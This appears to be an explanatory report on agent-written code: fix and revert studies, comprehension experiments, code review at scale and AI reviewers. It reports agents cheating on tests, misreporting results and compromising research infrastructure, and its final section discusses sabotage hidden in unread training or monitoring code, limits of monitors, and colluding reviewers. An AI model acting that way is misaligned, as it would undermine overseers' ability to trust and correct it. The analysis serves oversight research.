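Changes that took many rounds of work were more likely to need fixing later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files. A pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Repeated repair may be a warning sign, but as with long runs, difficult tasks could explain both the repairs and the later fixes.

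A second comparison gives agents a better result. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones:

| Author | Share followed by a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

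Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ clearly from the human rate. But Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes, 5.5%, in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. An agent can therefore look best or worst depending on whether researchers count reverts or fixes.

The revert figures are also less precise than they look. Kraishan searched for revert-like messages among later commits to the file each pull request had changed most, so some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file. The human pull requests all came from 810 projects where agents were also active, while about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. If some of those other projects rarely revert anything, the agents' revert rate could look low regardless of the quality of their code.

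Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to that most-changed file for every 100 lines in the original change. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Three later commits give a churn of 6 after a 50-line change and 0.6 after a 500-line change, so the difference in size could account for nearly all of the difference in churn.

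*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

### Who got the easy tasks?

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. People choose what to give an agent, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that they mostly give it repetitive, well-structured work. This alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose agents are worse than people at both routine and difficult tasks but mostly get the routine ones:

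| | Routine changes that need a fix | Difficult changes that need a fix | Share of tasks that are routine | All changes that need a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5% | 15% | 90% | 6.0% |
| People | 4% | 12% | 40% | 8.8% |

The agents do worse at each kind of task but look better overall because people kept the harder tasks for themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes within the same project, which controls for differences between projects but not for differences in task difficulty. If people in their sample also kept the harder tasks, the true odds ratio is higher than the 1.62 they found.

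The size of a change is an unreliable way to correct for difficulty, because renaming something in forty files can be easy and the hardest bug in a project may take one line to fix. Studies also disagree on which group makes larger changes. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that human pull requests added more lines, deleted more, and touched more files than agent ones. In Kraishan's sample, however, people had the smallest median change of any group.

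These studies follow only merged changes, so their results also depend on what reviewers reject. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes by agents are faulty, and reviewers catch 15 of those. They merge 85 changes, of which 5 are faulty, or about 6%. Suppose only 10 of every 100 human changes are faulty, but reviewers trust their colleagues and catch just 2. They merge 98 changes, of which 8 are faulty, or about 8%. Agents would look more reliable than people in the merged code, although they submitted twice as many faulty changes.

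Some of the higher fix rate for agents' changes might come from lighter review instead of from the work itself, and there are signs of lighter review in these projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. In their own data, the changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others.

A merge also doesn't mean the same thing in every project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make programs faster. A project's past merge rate and the author's record there did more to explain which fixes people merged than anything in the fix itself. For most merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the original, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

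The pull requests in both the fix and the revert comparisons date from before August 2025, an early period of use. Fix rates could have risen or fallen since then, because agents now use better models but people also give them harder tasks.

Even with current data, a follow-up fix shows that a change was faulty but doesn't show whether the code was hard to work on. Programmers can struggle for days with a program that never needed a fix, and an agent can repair its own mistake in minutes. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes were opened by the same agent that made the change. The record of such a fix shows that the program was repaired, but not whether anyone on the project learned why it had failed.

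## What people understand of code they did not write

When an agent fixes its own mistake, the program works again, but perhaps nobody has learned why it failed. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that such knowledge is the main product of programming, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He also argued that a program decays once the people who understand it have gone.

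### A compiler and its two teams

Naur called this knowledge a "theory", a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought that a programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that no document fully enables other people to do:

- Explain which part of the real world each part of the program deals with, and what the program leaves out.
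- Justify why each part is the way it is.
- See how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

Someone with the theory of the shop's program would know that postage and customs forms follow the same rounding rule, and would change both if the rule changed.

Naur's main example is a compiler that a team he calls group A wrote for a language L. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. It received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documents discussed at length. Group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested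 simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

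Naur bases this strong conclusion on only a few cases he saw or heard about. His compiler example shows that a motivated team with good documents can misjudge a design, but not that the team could never have learned it. The codepoetics essay *Holding A Theory* replies that a program itself passes on part of its theory. Chris Lattner's reading of the agents' C compiler supports this, since he recognised most of the design without asking anyone. But he already knew how compilers work, and the design was standard.

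### When the builder was an agent

Group B could ask group A for advice. After an agent's session ends, the nearest thing to group A is a new session of the same model, which has the files but doesn't remember the choices behind them. The new session is therefore roughly in group B's position, but with no group A to ask.

An agent-written program can be dead, by Naur's definition, on the day it is finished. Usually the person who set the task has part of the theory, because they know what the program is for, but they may not know why its parts are the way they are or where the next change should go. Storey, a computer scientist who has applied Naur's ideas to AI, considers the biggest risk with generated code to be that a team loses its ability to reason about safe changes.

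You could argue that the agent held a theory of the program during the session, since it could answer questions and justify its choices, though Naur thought only people could hold one. In an essay, codepoetics takes a middle position: a language model lacks a theory of the program, so it tends to extend the program in odd ways, but it is unusually good at following the traces a theory leaves in the code. This roughly fits the experiments on follow-up changes, in which agents often did well on code that passed its tests but sometimes missed behaviour that later changes depended on.

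### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

The term *cognitive debt* spread in 2026 as a name for this lack of understanding. Storey (2026) uses it to describe the unnoticed loss of a shared theory of what a program does and how it can change. Willison (2026) quotes Storey's point that even if agents write code that could be easy to understand, the people involved "may have simply lost the plot".

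In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably and defines the debt as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person genuinely understands. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, the study of practitioners' writing mentioned earlier, instead compares what a team understands with what it needs to understand for its present or future work.

The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the shop's program has 10,000 lines, of which its programmers understand 8,000, and an agent adds 40,000 lines that nobody reads. Under Osmani's definition, the gap grows from 2,000 lines to 42,000. Under the other definition, the shop has no debt if all future work stays within the 8,000 lines its programmers understand, but it has a serious debt if next week's change depends on 50 lines they don't. The second definition is more useful for deciding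 what to read, but a team can't apply it without guessing which code will have to change.

Technical debt is a problem in the code, while cognitive debt is a problem in people's understanding of it, so reducing one can increase the other. If an agent tidies a program overnight, the technical debt falls, but the people who knew the old layout have to learn a new one.

"Cognitive debt" also has an older meaning. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces it to a study of essay writing, where it meant a person's loss of mental engagement after using ChatGPT. A programmer can lose track of one program without becoming a worse programmer, so evidence for one kind of debt isn't automatically evidence for the other.

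Cognitive debt is sometimes worth taking on. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, compares it to the technical debt a startup accepts so that it can try out ideas quickly, and asks only that people understand the risk. That risk is close to zero for a script that somebody will run once and delete.

### Learning a library with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn when AI helps them with something new. In this Anthropic-backed experiment, 52 programmers did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

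The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents, because they need to recognise when code is wrong.

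Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
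| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have scored well because they were more curious.

A larger trial found that AI can help people learn. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Again, the gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

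### Finding errors in your own code

Learning a library is different from understanding a particular program, which Oertel and colleagues tested with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenter then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participant to find them.

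| Code | Planted errors found | Average time on the search | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Both of the participant's programs had passed the experimenter's tests before the errors were added, so a person can understand one working program better than another. One participant described checking the AI's code as "tests pass, zap, done".

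AI still seems worth using for tasks this small. It cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, and the later search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But with AI, people missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%, which matters if one of those errors reaches a customer.

The advantage of self-written code came partly from memory. Participants said they spotted 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Memory fades, so the gap might be smaller after six months. But it might be larger for a big program, where people need to remember why the parts fit together.

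### Explaining and predicting an agent's code

The participants in that experiment had to move code from the chat tool into their programs, whereas an agent edits the files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of working by asking 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files, let them review each edit and summarised what it had done. The others had a chatbot that offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

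The students then answered questions about their own code:

| Question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise their own code. That alone might not matter, since people can maintain a snippet without recognising it. The third result is more serious because it concerns the code's purpose.

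The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which suggests that agents impair some kinds of understanding more than others. But Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions were too easy. One asked what would happen if the page changed an element's name while the code still searched for the old one, which anyone who knows how web pages work could answer without knowing the program.

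In a final task, the students had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users started with more complete programs but understood them less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who inherits a good program can therefore extend it without fully understanding it, at least when the program is a game that fits in three files.

These were students using GPT-4.1, an old model, for under an hour. A better agent might write clearer code, or might need so little help that its users learn even less. Oertel and colleagues cite two smaller experiments with AI assistants. One, with 15 people, points in the same direction, since Copilot improved their work on an existing program but not their understanding of it. The other, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension.

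A survey reaches similar conclusions but is much weaker evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of faults and so benefits if people believe this. The survey also relied on respondents' descriptions of their work and did not test their understanding.

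### Asking an agent to explain the code

Perhaps nobody needs to understand a program in advance if a team can ask an agent to explain any part of it at any time. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 78% of developers said they or their teams already used AI to explain existing code. 66% rated it very or extremely effective for this, compared with 44% for debugging. The ratings are opinions, and Sonar sells tools for checking code, but it is easy to see why explanations are popular, since an agent can read a thousand lines and summarise them in seconds.

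How far to trust an agent's explanation of code depends on whether it describes what the code does or why it was written that way. If an agent says that the postage function charges 9 for a 2.5-kilo parcel, anybody can run the function and check. Claims about reasons are harder to check. If an agent in a new session reads `3 + 2 * math.ceil(kg)` and says that the 3 is the carrier's base charge, that is a sensible guess made after the fact, unless somebody recorded the reason.

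Asking the original agent before its session ends is better, because it still has its instructions and test results. But it could give a good-sounding reason that did not influence its choice. When agents left out parts of Bun to make it compile, they wrote long comments to justify their workarounds.

An agent's explanation can also be wrong about what code does if the agent only reads it. The agents' C compiler contained code to avoid repeating calculations, but Derek Jones found that this code had no effect on his test programs. An agent that only read the code would probably report that the compiler avoids repeated calculations. It would have to compile a program and look at the result to discover the fault.

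It is hard to find direct measurements of how often such explanations are true. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from thousands of artificial editing tasks given to six agents. The agents were nearly perfect at most of the tasks, however large the program, because they could write small scripts to search or run the code. In a harder task, they had to move the logic shared by two classes, which are bundles of related functions, into one place while keeping every difference between the classes. This required few edits but a lot of understanding, and accuracy fell as the classes grew.

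The agents seemed to rely too much on names and to miss single-line differences. If they explain code the same way, they will describe a function called `player_health` as handling a player's health even when it calculates postage. But an agent can fail to merge two classes and still describe each one correctly, so this experiment doesn't measure how often agents' explanations are wrong.

Even a low error rate would add up when a change depends on many parts of a program. If 5% of an agent's explanations are wrong, the errors are independent, and a change relies on ten explanations, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If readers caught these errors as often as Oertel and colleagues' participants found planted ones, the chance that no mistake survives would be about 94% for people who had written the code themselves and 85% for people who had never seen it. The real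 difference could well be larger, because those participants knew there were errors to find, and a wrong explanation usually sounds reasonable.

Explanations also help only people who ask for the right ones. Group B already had documents that discussed the compiler's facilities at length, but still failed to use those facilities. Group A helped by reviewing group B's proposals and pointing out what they had missed. A team might therefore get more from asking an agent "Does the program already have something that does this?" than from asking it to describe a file. In the web-game experiment, the six agent users who asked for explanations, with requests such as "First, explain the whole project", averaged 64% on the questions about their code, slightly below the other agent users. Six people are too few to draw a conclusion from, and Shen and Tamkin's results, also from small groups, suggest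 the opposite. However, the people who did well in that study had asked about code or concepts they were using at the time.

### Most code already has absent authors

It may seem unfair to fault agents for producing code that people don't understand, since many developers already work on programs whose authors left years ago. People also forget their own code. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, the developer Marty Lamb admits that programmers often look at their old work and wonder what they were thinking.

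The experiment with planted errors supports the objection. People found 80% of the errors in code they had written with AI, but only 66.9% in code they had never seen. Someone who has worked with an AI on a program is therefore better prepared to maintain it than someone who has just inherited it. A person who gives an agent a task and never looks at the code is probably more like the person who inherited it.

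However, teams usually lose their knowledge of a program gradually. Suppose five people understand it, and each has an independent 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all five leave in the same year is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Somebody usually remains to teach newcomers, which Naur thought was the only reliable way to pass on the theory of a program. If an agent wrote the program, there may be nobody to learn from even in the first week.

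Agents can also add code faster than people can learn it. If a team can study 1,000 lines a week and its agents add 5,000, after a year there are about 208,000 lines that nobody on the team has studied. Companies with old software have long had unfamiliar code too, but it usually took decades to build up that much. They also know more about how it behaves, because customers have been finding its faults all that time.

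## How people can oversee code they do not read

At some companies, agents already produce more code than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one such company for 28 months, and the company's records show which parts of review people there stopped doing.

### A company that doubled its output

The company, which the paper doesn't name, sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for commercial AI tools and didn't limit their use. The chief technology officer and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, along with logs of who had used AI and when.

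Early users of AI were already more productive than their coworkers, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a new target made everyone submit 10% more pull requests in one month, the subtraction would remove that 10% from the estimated effect of AI.

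Output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, and company-wide changes account for the rest. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. They don't seem to have raised output by cutting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

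The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed in these ways:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

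For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it came to handle 310. On this scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. So people were still reviewing carefully. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it's impossible to tell from the records how many did.

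Changes labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the reviewers had a growing backlog.

The merged code did not get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-authored changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes by the same author over the next two weeks. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality when people read less of the code. But He and colleagues note that their measures miss incidents and maintainability, and a team that understood its program less and less would probably not notice within two weeks.

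### How much laboratory code AI writes

AI laboratories depend on agents at least as heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experiments.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because extra lines are not always useful, but reviewers still have to read them. If a day's code took one hour to read in 2024, eight times as much would take eight hours at the same speed.

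In April 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Researchers still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

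IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind was done, and had a separate Claude model grade the result. The exact percentage therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, although grading errors would have to be very large to explain the whole increase.

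### What line-by-line review provided

Even before coding agents, people did not read every line with equal care. *Modern Code Review*, a research overview, reports that reviewers read from the first file to the last mainly when a change is under 175 lines. With larger changes, they choose their own order, and some skim the easy parts first.

Suppose an agent adds a discount for light parcels to the shop's program, and writes a second copy of `billable_kilos` to do it. A colleague who reads the change might find a defect, such as a wrong price for a parcel of exactly one kilo. They might also enforce the design by asking the agent to use the existing function. They learn that the discount exists and where it is in the code. By approving the change, they accept some responsibility for it, so there is somebody to ask when a customer complains.

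Programmers tend to think the purpose of code review is to find defects. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers gave this as their main reason for reviewing code, yet only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. In other comments, reviewers taught, shared context and suggested better approaches. A count of comments doesn't measure their value, since one that prevents data loss can be worth more than fifty about names. But it does show how much a team could lose by replacing reviewers with a bug detector.

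Google's engineering book, which Abseil publishes online, describes how the company divides code review between people. One engineer checks that a change is correct, and an owner of that part of the codebase then decides whether it belongs there. The owner doesn't have to study every line.

Automatic checks can do much of the searching for defects, although tests leave many gaps. Checks can also enforce written design rules, such as a ban on the postage code reading the customer database. An AI reviewer might find the second copy of `billable_kilos` if it searches the program for similar code. The owner still has to decide whether the shop should have a light-parcel discount at all.

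People don't learn anything about the code when it passes an automated check. They could learn from an AI-written summary of each change, but only if they read it. Responsibility is the hardest part of code review to automate. Anthropic's AI reviewer doesn't approve changes, and a person still decides what to merge. Someone is therefore always on record as responsible, but this means little if that person had neither the time nor the knowledge to judge the change.

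### Understanding everything that ships

The strictest view is that a person should understand all code before anyone uses it. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, doesn't go quite that far, but gives the best reasons for it. The effects of bad architecture take months or years to appear, so no test can measure them on the day of the merge. Experienced programmers often recognise the signs much earlier because they have spent years repairing similar mistakes. A team that stops reading code loses this early warning. Eventually it also runs out of people who could give one, since programmers learn to recognise bad code by making mistakes and fixing them.

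This argument works even if agents usually write good code, because somebody still has to recognise the exceptions.

Reading all the code limits how much agents can speed up a team. If review takes 20% of the team's time and agents do all the other work instantly, the team can become at most five times as fast (1 / 0.2 = 5). Anthropic describes this limit, known as Amdahl's law, in its own work. A team that reads everything could still benefit greatly from agents, but it couldn't merge eight times as much code without spending more time on review.

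People who hold this view must assume that readers understand the code and notice what the checks miss, but readers often don't. In the experiment with planted errors, participants missed a third of the errors in code they hadn't seen before, even though they knew there were errors to find. Nedelcu also treats it as a fact that projects written entirely by AI turn into an unmaintainable mess. The experiments on follow-up changes found a much smaller handicap, although none ran for the months or years that Nedelcu has in mind.

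### Reading according to risk

Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code. He now thinks that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is only one way to review. How much code a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani says he helps build an AI coding tool, so he has an interest in people trusting generated code.

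Suppose a careful reading costs $100 of an engineer's time and lowers the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 1%. The reading is worth the money if the fault would cost more than $10,000 ($100 / 0.01). A misaligned button on a shop's website wouldn't cost that much, but charging every customer twice might.

When the amount of review depends on risk, somebody has to estimate that risk before reading the change, and the estimate can be wrong. *Code Review That Scales* (2025) gives the example of a small internal tool that three people are building. It seems to need much less review than a trading platform, but it may hold a password that allows changes to the company's live data.

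Opaque code makes it harder to estimate the risk of a change. An edit to `billable_kilos` looks like a minor pricing change unless you know that the customs forms use the same function. A team can call a change low-risk only if it knows what depends on the code, so choosing what to review by risk works best where the structure is already clear. Even if the unread changes are all harmless, they can accumulate until nobody knows the program well enough to tell which changes are dangerous.

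A team can check its estimates by reading a random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip. If a careful reader finds no serious faults in a sample of 60, the true rate of serious faults in those changes is probably below 5%. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

### Treating code as a compiled product

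Almost nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces. Doug Turnbull, a search engineer, argues that generated code is becoming like machine code, with tests as the real source code, which agents compile into programs. In his view, if a program does the wrong thing, somebody left out a test, and the remedy is to add it. StrongDM, a software company, built a "software factory" on a related idea in 2025 and described it publicly in February 2026. The company judges agents' programs by scenarios that it hides from the agents, so that they can't write code tailored to those scenarios.

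There are good reasons to judge code by its behaviour instead of reading it. Users only encounter a program's behaviour. If an agent can easily rebuild a part of the program, that part's untidy structure matters little, because nobody has to repair it by hand. And where an exact check exists, as in matching decompilation, reading the code adds no evidence that it behaves correctly.

In other ways, a coding agent checked by tests differs from a compiler. A C program determines what the machine code must do for every valid input, and the compiler has to preserve that, but a test suite determines the answer only for the cases it contains. The five postage tests, for example, don't determine the price of a 2.5-kilo parcel. Osmani also points out that engineers could certify older code generators, while a model doesn't reliably give the same answer twice.

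Anyone who takes this view therefore has to assume that the checks cover everything that matters, including attacks and accidents nobody has thought of. Keeping test scenarios secret from the agent doesn't help if nobody wrote a scenario for the problem. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the agent learns which scenarios it failed and tries again. Turnbull himself describes the approach as an extreme, and says that projects built this way immediately become legacy code, so people have to add tests from the outside in, starting with the most important functions.

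Osmani's rule explains much of the disagreement about whether to read code. Under this rule, a team should read everything, as Nedelcu would prefer, if its checks are poor and failures are permanent, but almost nothing if its checks are nearly exact and any failure takes a minute to undo. People on opposite sides are often disagreeing about how good their checks are. Many of the checks that now matter most are AI reviewers.

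### What AI reviewers catch

AI review is already routine. Osmani's earlier essay *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in over a fifth of all reviews on GitHub.

Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs had escaped the company's existing checks, so they were probably harder to spot than average. According to Osmani, Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company introduced the reviewer.

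A false-alarm rate below 1% is excellent if accurate, but the true rate may be higher because busy engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The rate also doesn't measure how much the reviewer misses, since a tool that reported only blatant mistakes could have an equally low rate.

Anthropic's analysis of past incidents is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human review, but not for replacing people with one. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs and 20 reach customers. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 20 reduces the number to about 13. If the company then stops human review, the outcome depends on how many of the other 80 the AI catches, which the analysis doesn't cover. If it catches half of them, about 53 bugs will reach customers. The company that He and colleagues studied did replace part of its human review with AI.

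A team could use several AI reviewers. *AI Code Review* describes a comparison by Osmani in which four tools flagged 617 places in some code. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. The article concludes that each additional tool finds mostly new problems, as long as it differs from the others.

The low overlap is good news if each tool specialises in a different kind of problem, but there are less favourable explanations. One is that the tools miss most problems. If all 617 places were real problems, and each tool had the same independent chance of detecting any given one, that chance would have to be only about 4.4% for 93.4% of them to be found by only one tool. The four tools together would then have missed about five problems for each one they found. Another explanation is that many of the flags were false alarms, which different tools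 would rarely raise in the same place. The overlap alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so somebody would have to check which of the flagged places were real problems.

The comparison also does not show whether a reviewer shares the blind spots of an author from the same model family. To test that, researchers could collect faults in code written by one model and see whether reviewers from the same family miss more of them than equally capable reviewers from other families. Neither Anthropic nor Osmani reports such a test, although Claude now reviews a great deal of code that Claude wrote.

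Blind spots shared by an agent and its reviewer could let many more mistakes through. Suppose an agent catches 60% of its own mistakes before it submits a change, and a reviewer model catches 60% of all mistakes. If their misses are independent, 16% of the mistakes get past both (0.4 × 0.4). But suppose 30% of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, so neither catches them, and each model catches about 86% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but 31% of the mistakes get past both, nearly twice as many.

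A model that reviews code probably shares some blind spots with the model that wrote it, because models from one family learn from similar data. But the reviewer starts with a fresh context and different instructions, and can catch real errors even when it is the same model. The agents that reviewed Bun's translation into Rust caught real errors but missed some regressions.

### When the unread code trains or monitors AI

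Bloated code is a good place to hide something. Suppose somebody adds this to the shop's postage function:

```python
if parcel["ref"] == "QX7714":
    return 0
```

A line of code that ships one parcel free, based on its reference number, would stand out in a two-line function but not among four hundred undocumented exceptions. Ordinary tests would miss it unless one happened to use that number. An agent could also write such a line innocently, perhaps by copying an example from a test, so a reader who found it couldn't tell from the code alone whether anyone had meant harm.

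Overseeing unread code matters more at an AI laboratory than at a shop, because training software determines which behaviour a model is rewarded for, and monitoring software determines which of an agent's actions a person sees. Agents now write much of the code at these companies. At OpenAI, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of researchers' agent use in January 2026, and it has grown since.

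Faults in monitoring software are easy to overlook because they can look like good news. Customers complain when a shop charges the wrong price, but a monitor that accidentally skips very long transcripts raises fewer alarms, so the agents seem to be behaving better. People can test the monitor by planting transcripts of known bad behaviour, but only of the kinds they think of.

People see little of this work directly, judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures, as reported by IT之家. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it makes them very dependent on the ranking. Another limit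 is that these systems monitor how agents behave while they work, and an agent can behave impeccably while writing code that will later fail.

Agents have already cheated on tests and misreported their results. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. OpenAI doesn't say that unread code played a part. One employee at Anthropic, which measures its agents closely, describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

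*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether models do what people intend, or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports finding sabotage that a model had hidden in its training or monitoring code, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked.

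For sabotage to succeed, a model would have to be inclined to attempt it, be able to hide it, and get it past the reviewers. Better review addresses only the last of these, and how much it helps depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer that shares the author's accidental blind spots would miss some faults more or less at random, while one that shares a hidden aim would approve the very changes that review most needs to catch. Using a reviewer from a different model family is therefore a more valuable precaution for training code than for a postage calculator, even without a direct measurement of shared blind spots.

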